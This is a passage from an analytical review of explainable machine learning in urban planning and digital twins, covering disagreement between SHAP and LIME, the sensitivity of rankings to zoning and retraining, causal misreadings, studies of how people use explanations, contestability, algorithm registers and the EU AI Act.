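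### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-one had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They mostly compared which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, because nearly all thought the values each method assigned weren't comparable.

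The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was stronger on credit data with 20 inputs, perhaps because more inputs can be ordered in more ways. When the researchers asked practitioners how they chose between conflicting explanations, 86% of the answers described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or no rule.

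None of those data came from cities, but a study of truck crashes in Fortaleza, Brazil, shows the same problem. *Beyond aggregation* (Ullah, Pinheiro et al., 2026) used XGBoost to predict crashes in small hexagonal zones from 16 inputs, such as road density and land use. For fatal crashes, roundabout density ranked second by XGBoost's own importance score, but its SHAP values were close to zero. A road engineer who saw only one of these results might prioritize roundabouts or ignore them, depending on which result it was.

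Some disagreements between explanation methods are harmless because the methods answer different questions. In a constructed example, a model's predicted temperature falls by 0.25°C for each percentage point of tree cover and rises by 0.05°C for each point of building density. A district has average tree cover but is 40 points denser than average. LIME ranks trees first because a point of tree cover changes the prediction more than a point of density does. SHAP ranks density first because the district's extra density raises its prediction 2°C above average, while its average tree cover adds nothing. If the model is right about trees, LIME's ranking is more useful for deciding what to change, while SHAP's is more useful for understanding why the district's prediction is high.

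### Zones and coordinates

Researchers have to divide a city into zones before they can count crashes or measure land use in each. Geographers have long known that the choice of zones can change the results, and call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Suppose that trucks leaving a warehouse crash at a junction 300 metres away. In small hexagons, the warehouse and the crash may fall in different zones, and in neighbourhoods they probably share one. Ullah and colleagues repeated their analysis on neighbourhoods, and the importance ranks for fatal crashes changed:

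| Input | Rank with hexagons | Rank with neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway lanes | 1 | 5 |
| Roundabouts | 2 | 15 |
| Truck traffic | 3 | 3 |
| Job density | 4 | 14 |
| Industrial land | 9 | 1 |
| Sites that generate freight trips | 10 | 2 |
| Residential land | 14 | 4 |

Only one of these seven, truck traffic, kept its rank. The fit statistic was negative for both models (−0.02 for hexagons and −0.39 for neighbourhoods), which normally means a model predicts worse than simply using the average. The ranks may therefore be mostly noise. Modellers should check a model's accuracy before looking at any explanation, since a ranking looks equally tidy whether or not the model works.

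Other evidence suggests that some findings hold when the zones change. *Data aggregation impacts on built environment-mode share models around public transit stations* (Abdollahpour, Le and colleagues, 2025) examines how people commute around 2,794 American rail and rapid-bus stations. The choice of zones affected the results of both conventional statistics and machine learning, but findings for several inputs, including job density and the density of road junctions, stayed largely consistent. Results also varied less when the researchers defined the area around a station by distance along the streets instead of by a circle.

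*Land Use, Street Design, and Older Adults' Active Travel* (2026) analyzed a survey of 2,494 older people in Wuhan using six definitions of the area around a home. Broad features such as land-use mix and access to transit outweighed details of street design under all six definitions. A city can run the same check with little effort and ignore any ranking of features that holds for only one set of zones.

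Including coordinates as inputs also changes the explanation. Distance to the city centre, for example, can be calculated from a place's coordinates, so a model that has both can use either, and the explanation may credit location instead of distance. *Reframing Spatial Dependence as Geographic Feature Attribution* (2025) reports a correlation above 0.94 on artificial maps between the credit that coordinates received and local Moran's I, a standard measure of how much neighbouring places resemble each other. The credit for location therefore seems to show mostly where similar values cluster. Good schools, old sewers and past planning decisions can all produce clusters, and a planner can't tell from a map of this credit which of them caused a particular cluster.

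Pooling very different places can also blur an explanation. *Local Spatial TreeSHAP* (2026), a study of flood resilience, reports that SHAP values often look scattered when all places are plotted together, and it compares ways of grouping the places first. When it grouped them by how urban they were, the values ranged widely from negative to positive in the most urban group but were almost all negative in the least urban one.

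### Retraining

A city that updates its twin will retrain its models, and the explanations may change even if the accuracy doesn't. In the tree example, one training run might produce the formula that uses only density, and the next might produce the one that uses only trees. The credit for trees would jump from 0 to 6 degrees, though no prediction for a real block had changed. Someone who compared the two reports might think the city's climate had changed.

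Modellers can retrain on resampled data many times and report the range of each value, as Li did for house prices around Seattle. If the credit for trees ranges from 0 to 6, the data can't separate the effect of trees from that of density. But a narrow range doesn't show that the data can separate them, because many training programs penalise large weights, for instance by adding up their squares. Such a program would give trees and density 3 each every time, whatever their real effects, because 3² + 3² is less than 6² + 0².

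### Explaining the surrogate

An explanation method applied to a surrogate describes the surrogate, not the simulator behind it. The surrogate for the bridge in an earlier section was trained on runs that narrowed the bridge by up to half, and the residential street stayed empty in all of them. The bridge's capacity would therefore get a Shapley value of exactly zero for traffic on that street. Residents might conclude that the bridge doesn't affect their street, although the simulator sends 80 vehicles an hour there when the bridge closes.

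Surrogates have an advantage here because modellers choose the training runs and can vary trees and density independently, which no real city does. The explanation can then separate the effect of trees from that of density, but the credit it gives trees reflects the simulator's rule about trees.

### The rest of the city stays fixed

Janzing and colleagues justify the marginal form by imagining a change to one input that leaves the others unaffected. That is easy to do in a computer, but in a city changing one input often changes the others.

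On a road at capacity, the standard congestion curve gives 3 minutes of delay on a 20-minute trip. A learned model that reproduced this curve perfectly would predict that 10% more capacity cuts the delay to 2 minutes, and any explanation method that changes only the capacity would give the same saving. But if new traffic fills the extra space, as Duranton and Turner found on American interstates, the delay will return to 3 minutes. The explanation would be faithful to the model, but the council would have paid for a time saving that drivers don't get. The same can happen with any feedback loop.

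### From rankings to advice

*Spatiotemporal Heterogeneity of AI-Driven Traffic Flow Patterns and Land Use Interaction* (2026) presents SHAP results as guidance for choosing between transport and land-use measures. Transit stop density was the most important predictor of ridership, with an average SHAP value of 0.201, ahead of land-use mix. The paper therefore suggests that better transit supply may raise demand more than mixing land uses would.

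Suppose planners put one stop in a neighbourhood for every 500 people who would use transit anyway, and each stop attracts another 100 riders. A neighbourhood with four stops then has 2,400 riders, and a model learns to predict 600 riders per stop. If a neighbourhood has two more stops than average, SHAP attributes 1,200 riders to the extra stops, but building two more would add only 200. The paper also presents rankings that barely changed between seasons as reassuring, but they would be stable in this example too, because the stops stay where demand is high all year.

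In Fortaleza, places with many traffic signals had more crashes, and Ullah and colleagues' policy advice includes optimising the density of traffic controls. But cities tend to install signals at busy junctions, so signals could mark dangerous places while preventing some of the crashes there.

There seems to be no audit of how often urban papers make this mistake. The closest evidence is from business research, where *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42.5% misinterpreted the explanations. One doubtful claim was that rankings give policymakers evidence for ways to improve an outcome. Urban researchers may do better or worse, but they use the same software and face the same temptation to misread its explanations.

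Some urban papers are more careful. *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* (2026) states that importance is predictive, not causal, and uses SHAP to screen census tracts for policy attention. That is defensible for finding tracts where few households will have broadband, because a good prediction is enough. It is not enough for choosing between a subsidy and a new cable, which requires knowing what each would change.

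### Tests with known answers

Researchers can check whether an explanation is correct by using artificial data whose true relationships they set themselves, as Li did in the last section's example. In that test, a random forest was less accurate than a neural network, and its explanation was much noisier.

*Can Moran Eigenvectors Improve Machine Learning of Spatial Data?* (2025) ran a similar test on a map of US counties. One invented effect was strongly positive in states such as Arizona and Montana and strongly negative in Texas and Florida. The three best models, a neural network and two models built from decision trees, reproduced this pattern from coordinates alone and also recovered a U-shaped effect of another input. A random forest was again less accurate, and its explanation understated how much the effects varied between places. A spatial regression that used linear formulas missed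 the curved effects altogether. *Do Location Encoders Capture Spatial Effects?* (2026) makes such tests easier to compare by scoring each model on the correlation between the true and recovered maps of an effect.

These results are encouraging for the methods, but the tests are easier than a real city. The models receive the inputs that the researchers used to generate the outcome, whereas a city's data always leave out some causes. A harder test would keep a city's real maps of trees, density and income, with their correlations, and invent only the temperatures. If the modellers make trees the only source of cooling and the explanation attributes the cooling to density, they know not to trust the method on that city's real temperatures. They could also delete one cause before training to see which other inputs its effect is attributed to.

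### Finding faults

The failures above mostly come from using explanations to choose policies. Explanations are better at exposing problems in a model or its data. In the tree example, a marginal credit of zero shows that the model ignores trees, so it would forecast no cooling from any planting scheme. A city that learns this can avoid using the model to assess planting schemes. An explanation might also show that a flood model relies most on the date staff closed the complaint, which won't be known when the model makes a forecast.

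*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside debugging and validation. It proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This may reduce confusion, but a model can still be wrong about trees when all the methods agree.

Explanations also help find a model's faults only if people look for them. Kumar and colleagues describe a company where managers judged a model useful based only on its list of important inputs, because some of them matched business intuition. Planners who expect trees to matter may likewise approve a model because it ranks trees as the most important input.

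### Asking the causal question

Some versions of SHAP include assumptions about causes. The software package *shapr* (2025) offers asymmetric Shapley values, which add causes before their effects. If the user assumes that buildings displace trees, density comes first and gets all 6 degrees, whereas trees get all 6 if the user assumes that protected parks keep buildings out. The package also offers causal Shapley values, for which the user must state which groups of inputs share a hidden common cause.

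*Paris as a 15-Minute City* (2026) tests how much an explanation of travel in Paris depends on the assumed orderings, and states that these orderings don't identify causes. This is a good use of the method, because a conclusion that holds under every plausible ordering deserves more trust than one that depends on a particular ordering.

Another version, do-SHAP, includes the effects a change has through other inputs. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) illustrates it with salaries. A degree can lead to a more senior job, an effect the marginal form leaves out. The conditional form includes that effect, but it also treats a degree as if it could change someone's age. For a new metro station, do-SHAP would count the riders who come because the station attracts new housing, but it wouldn't treat the station as if it could change the district's distance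 from the centre. The user has to supply a diagram of what affects what. The usual diagrams don't allow loops, so modellers have to represent feedback year by year, with this year's traffic affecting next year's housing.

A city can also simulate the policy instead of relying on an explanation. A physical model of shade, wind and evaporation can add trees to a fully built block even if no such block in the city has them. The result depends on the model's rules for how trees cool the air and on whether the planted trees survive, but engineers can test those rules on individual streets.

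The most direct test would be to plant trees in some fully built blocks, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. Once those blocks reach average tree cover, the three formulas predict 36, 33 and 30°C, a difference that an ordinary thermal camera could detect. But trees take years to grow, so the city would have to start well before it needs the answer.

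## What do planners, residents and regulators need to be shown?

A misleading explanation does harm only if someone acts on it, so it matters how people use explanations. The evidence on planners is limited to one small study with professionals, some interviews with city staff, and several large experiments in which members of the public estimated home prices. None of these measured whether an explanation changed a real planning decision.

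### Six professionals in the Bronx

*IF-City* (2022) describes a planning tool and its test with three urban planners and three urban designers, who each used it for two hours. Most of the tool is a simulator built from written formulas. The user edits buildings on a 3D map of the area around Southern Boulevard in the Bronx. The program then assigns simulated residents to homes, calculates how much each one gains from nearby parks, shops and offices, and turns the differences into an inequality index. The researchers based the residents' tastes on visits by 4,247 users of Foursquare, an app for recording places people go.

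The participants had to cut the index from 95 to 60 or less and raise the average benefit from 190 to at least 220, while keeping population and floor area within 10% of their original values. Charts and maps showed them which residents were worse off and where those residents lived. The program recalculated everything after each edit, so participants could try out ideas. It could also recommend changes to particular blocks, ranked by their contribution to reducing inequality, as measured by Shapley values.

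All six participants started with trial and error, and four reached the target that way in 40 to 90 minutes. They then tried the top recommendations, which cut the index much further, and all six judged them feasible. The charts also led most participants to look for the worst-off group and overlook that the best-off group adds to inequality too.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. Nobody did the task without the explanations, so the study can't show that the explanations led to better plans. Also, the target was the simulator's own index, so a lower score means a fairer neighbourhood only if the formulas are right.

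The Shapley values in this tool are closer to advice than the ones in earlier sections, because they divide up the effect of proposed changes instead of describing a place as it is. But they hold only if the user makes all the changes. In a constructed example, a new park on either of two neighbouring blocks would cut the index by 12, and parks on both would cut it by 14. Each park has a Shapley value of 7, though building just one would cut the index by 12. If the index fell by 14 only when both parks were built, each would still have a value of 7, but building one would achieve nothing.

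### Thousands of people and some apartments

The controlled experiments used learned models and members of the public. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,800 people across four experiments to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression. Everyone got the same predictions, but only some people saw the formula.

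In a study of apartment pricing, people who saw the model as a simple formula with two inputs were better at guessing what it would predict. They didn't follow its advice more closely, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The study also included a few apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct those prices than people who couldn't.

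The researchers suspect that the formula gave people too much to look at. When they added a note pointing out the strange layouts, the difference almost disappeared. People who saw the formula also caught more of the errors in an experiment where they made their own estimate before seeing the model's. A planning office could copy both ideas at almost no cost. Staff could write down a rough forecast before opening the twin, and the twin could flag any case unlike its training data, such as a full bridge closure when its surrogate model was trained only on partial ones.

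Eight years later, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, compared types of explanation directly. They divided 236 people into four groups, who estimated house prices with a model's help and either no explanation or one of three kinds:

| Explanation | Invented example | Closer to the true price than with no explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Importance scores | "Floor area matters most" | Not significantly |
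| One counterfactual | "With 100 m², the price would pass $400,000" | Not significantly |
| A range of counterfactuals | "With 95 to 120 m², the price would pass $400,000" | Yes |

People who saw ranges also chose to rely on the model more often. This result is tentative, because the three kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly from one another and no group got better at predicting the model's output. The extra reliance also disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house. Still, most urban studies publish importance scores, and in this study those scores helped the people who saw them very little.

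Relying more on a model is good only when the model is right. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with over 1,500 people in which explanations made participants more likely to accept a model's decisions, including the wrong ones. This may be partly because people barely read the explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues were surprised to find that participants in their online study often spent little time on them.

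Planners could do better than these participants because they know their city, have weeks instead of minutes, and may have to defend a decision in court. They could also do worse if they trust a model that their own office bought. Researchers could easily test this directly by giving planners a set of forecasts, some with a planted error such as a trip table that is 10% too large, and comparing how many errors they catch with a feature ranking, with a list of assumptions, and with neither. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

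### What people ask for

In the Hamburg interviews behind the Urban Model Platform, one official told Herzog and colleagues that residents want to know which variants the city considered and which parameters led to the result. Another said that most officials want to use models and compare scenarios but are happy to leave model building to researchers. A third doubted that a steering committee would ever use the platform, and expected the committee to keep emailing reports as PDFs. If that is right, the information planners need about a model has to fit in a PDF.

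The professionals in the Bronx study wanted to know how the program had calculated its recommendations. One also said that a design should guarantee benefits for poor, elderly and disabled people, but the tool grouped residents by tastes such as outdoor recreation. Mohareb (2025), in *AI-Powered Digital Twins for Participatory Urban Planning*, reports that when city departments in Gothenburg used a twin to discuss cutting carbon emissions, participants cared most about clear visuals and readable narratives. *Reasoning Is All You Need for Urban Planning AI* (2025) adds that planners have to justify decisions in legal reviews and to the public, which means tracing causes and effects as well as predicting outcomes.

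A feature ranking meets few of these requests. The table applies them to the made-up bridge closure from the first section.

| Question | Does a feature ranking answer it? | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs does the forecast depend on most? | Yes | The ranking |
| What did the modellers assume? | No | Nobody stops driving, and the residential street takes 10 minutes when empty |
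| What else did the city consider? | No | The same forecast for closing one direction only |
| Who gains and who loses? | No | 800 drivers lose 2.6 minutes each, the residential street gets 80 more vehicles an hour, and the streets by the bridge get 600 fewer |
| How wrong could it be? | No | Between 0 and 80 vehicles on the residential street |

Modellers can fill in the right-hand column without an explanation method, by listing their assumptions and running the model a few more times. If a learned model can't run the alternatives, as with the Paris network and a closed bridge, that is a good reason not to base the decision on its forecast.

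### Objecting to a fine, and to a forecast

Someone can understand a model perfectly and still have no way to challenge it, while a driver can successfully appeal a parking fine based on image recognition without knowing anything about the technology.

*Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes how Amsterdam enforces paid parking. Cars with cameras drive round the city, a learned model reads licence plates, and the system looks up each plate in a national parking register. If the driver hasn't paid within five minutes of the scan, a human inspector checks four photos for a valid reason, such as unloading, and sends a colleague on a scooter if in doubt. Drivers have six weeks to appeal on a website that shows them the photos.

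Alfrink and colleagues draw on a distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it. "The register showed no payment for this plate" explains a fine. Justifying the fine means showing that it was right by some outside standard, here the parking rules. A driver who was unloading a sofa can accept the explanation and still win the appeal. Alfrink and colleagues call a system contestable if people can intervene throughout its life and those it affects have a procedure for disputing it with those who control it.

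To explore how a city might extend people's ability to appeal AI decisions, researchers made a video about an imaginary camera car whose decisions people could contest, and interviewed 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI. Three difficulties came up. Participating residents may not represent the rest, the new procedures have to fit the city's existing democratic ones, and cities need more capacity to build and run AI responsibly. The researchers didn't interview drivers or build the system, so the study can't show whether more people would appeal or win their appeals.

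People need to know about a right before they can use it. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) covers a study for the Dutch data protection authority in which nearly two in five respondents didn't know they can ask for human intervention when an automated system makes an important decision about them.

A planning forecast is harder to challenge than a fine because it isn't a decision about any one person. Nobody gets a letter with an appeal deadline about the forecast of 80 extra cars on the residential street. Hespanhol, de Lange and Verhoeff (2026), in *Civic Urban AI*, argue that urban AI puts residents in a triple bind by making decisions about them, turning them into data without their consent and leaving them out of the debate.

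Residents would need to see the modellers' assumptions and have a promise that the city will rerun the model if one of them is wrong. For example, if the city publishes its assumption that the residential street takes 10 minutes to drive when empty, a resident could check it by timing the drive at five in the morning. If the drive takes 15 minutes, the forecast falls from 80 cars to none. A chart showing that "bridge capacity" is the most important input would not give that resident anything to check.

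Some agencies and residents have had better tools for challenging a model. Portland's agencies could reject Replica's data because their contract set the criteria for accepting it, and New York's open spreadsheet lets anyone try a different toll. Hamburg's platform could host a rival model from a university or a residents' group. Few residents have the time or skill to use such tools, so *AI-in-the-Loop Planning for Transportation Electrification* (2025), based on case studies in Austin, Texas, calls for simple interfaces through which the public could audit planning AI. A city could also pay an independent modeller to test residents' objections, as some courts appoint their own experts.

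### Public registers

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms that government bodies use, with a short description of each. In June 2026, the national Algorithm Register of the Netherlands held 1,450 descriptions from 513 organisations, up from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025. According to NL Digital Government, the interior ministry wants to reach 1,600 in 2026 and improve the quality of the descriptions.

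Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, found that public bodies are selective about what they disclose, and that watchdogs and oversight authorities don't currently find the registers useful. But Nieuwenhuizen calls filling them in a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", because having to complete an entry may make an organisation more careful about its algorithms.

In spring 2026, one Algorithm Register entry covered several kinds of image recognition used in Amsterdam, including waste detection, and the entry's impact-assessment field was blank. The entry is an overview, so the assessments may be elsewhere, but a resident would have to search for them.

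People can learn from a register entry that a city has a traffic model, but to judge the model they would also need to know what it forecast for earlier projects and what happened. A field for this information would probably be more useful to a watchdog than another paragraph on how the algorithm works, although few cities could fill it in today.

### A twin made of conversations

*Coding Urban Intelligences* (Gordon, Lees and colleagues, 2026) proposes a twin of Boston's Fenway neighbourhood with AI agents, built from conversations in the community instead of sensor feeds. The twin would stay incomplete on purpose. Because this is a proposal, there are no results to assess.

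The idea fits part of Moroni's argument that much of what people know about their city is tacit and scattered. Residents might explain in conversation why they avoid a certain corner at night, which a traffic counter can't record. *Urban futures in the mirror of technology* (Knopf et al., 2025) compares twins in Boston, Namur and Munich and finds that the way a twin represents a city develops together with ideas about how to govern it. So even a twin that uses only sensor data reflects someone's choices, though it may look neutral.

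Such a twin would need different tests, because it might predict which objections residents will raise but couldn't predict traffic after a bridge closure. Its builders could hold back some conversations and check whether the agents anticipated what people said in them. They could also ask participants whether an agent's account of their views is fair. Two problems described earlier would still apply, since language models tend to push individuals towards an average persona, and the people who join community conversations may not be typical. The worst outcome would be a council consulting the agents instead of residents because it is quicker.

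### How much to publish

If a city publishes its model and data, outsiders can look for errors that its staff missed. Mohareb wants city contracts to require vendors to publish their models and validation results for public review. The main objections concern privacy, trade secrets and misuse of the information, and they apply to different parts of a twin.

Privacy mostly concerns the input data. If a table of trips shows one person going from a suburb to a particular clinic at 3 a.m., neighbours may work out who it is. Cities can merge districts or leave out small counts, but night workers may then be missing from the table, as with Replica's data.

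Herzog and colleagues describe ways for a company to let others use its model without revealing trade secrets in the code. The company can run the model on its own servers and return only results, or it and the city can use a "clean room", where the model runs on confidential data and neither side can see what the other has supplied. Outsiders can learn a lot by running a model, even if they can't see its code. They could raise the toll by $1, for instance, and see how many fewer cars the model predicts. The company would have to log every version change, or two people might unknowingly test different versions.

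The third objection is that people will game a system they understand. The Dutch competition and consumer regulator, the ACM, told NL Digital Government that it describes some of its algorithms only in broad terms, because full disclosure could undermine its oversight. That is a good reason to keep parking patrol routes secret, but a weaker one for withholding traffic forecasts, which offer little to exploit. Land-use forecasts are a harder case, because publishing an early map of expected growth could push up land prices, while withholding it could enrich insiders.

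Except in a few sensitive cases, these objections don't apply to the assumptions behind a forecast, the validation results or the record of past forecasts. A city that can publish only part of a twin should start with these. They are also more useful to most people than the code, because hardly anyone could find a wrong trip table by reading a neural network's parameters.

### What the EU AI Act covers

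The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act puts its strictest general duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI intended as a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure.

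By that standard, a learned model that warns of a bursting water main would probably count. A forecast of where traffic will go when a bridge closes probably wouldn't, because nobody uses it to keep the road safe from one hour to the next. Many planning models may not be AI under the Act, since the preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. That probably excludes most conventional simulators, although calibration makes their status less clear. A single twin could therefore contain a pressure monitor that is subject to strict legal requirements and a housing model that is subject to none under these provisions.

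Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that let the organisation using the system interpret its output. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy in testing, and the known circumstances in which using it could create risks. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life but sets no figure. If a system keeps learning after launch, its developers must also deal with feedback loops in which biased outputs affect later inputs, as in the predictive policing simulations.

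Article 13 of the EU AI Act is written for the organisation that uses the system, such as a water company, not for the public. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, but it exempts road traffic and utilities, so the Act would do little for someone on the residential street.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for the systems on this list. Before then, cities could ask for the information in Articles 13 and 15 of the Act in every contract for a planning model, whether or not the model counts as AI.

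### Documents and assurance cases

Professional guidance can fill part of the gap. Model cards are a common way to document learned models. Each card briefly states what a model is for, what data it was trained on, and how accurate it is for different groups or conditions. The British government's Aqua Book, which covers analysis in general, assigns quality assurance to someone other than the people who do the work.

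An assurance case goes further than a model card by arguing for a claim about a system. It breaks the claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. Engineers have long used such cases for safety in fields like aviation and railways. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has developed Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance, an open-source tool for writing assurance cases, and has worked on applying it to digital twins.

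In a constructed example, the main claim is that the bridge forecast is good enough to decide whether to close the bridge.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The program solves its equations | The remaining error is below the British guideline of 0.1% | None |
| The model reproduces today's traffic | Screenline totals are within 5% of the counts | None |
| The residential street takes 10 minutes when empty | A modeller's estimate | Nobody has timed it |
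| Drivers will respond as the model predicts | None | A trial closure, or the record of an earlier one |

The decision depends on the last two rows, but a vendor could make the forecast look thoroughly checked by writing at length about the first two. An assurance case makes the gaps easier to see, but only if it includes the rows with no evidence. Vendors have little reason to include those rows, so the city, or someone working for the residents, should write the list of claims before the vendor supplies the evidence.
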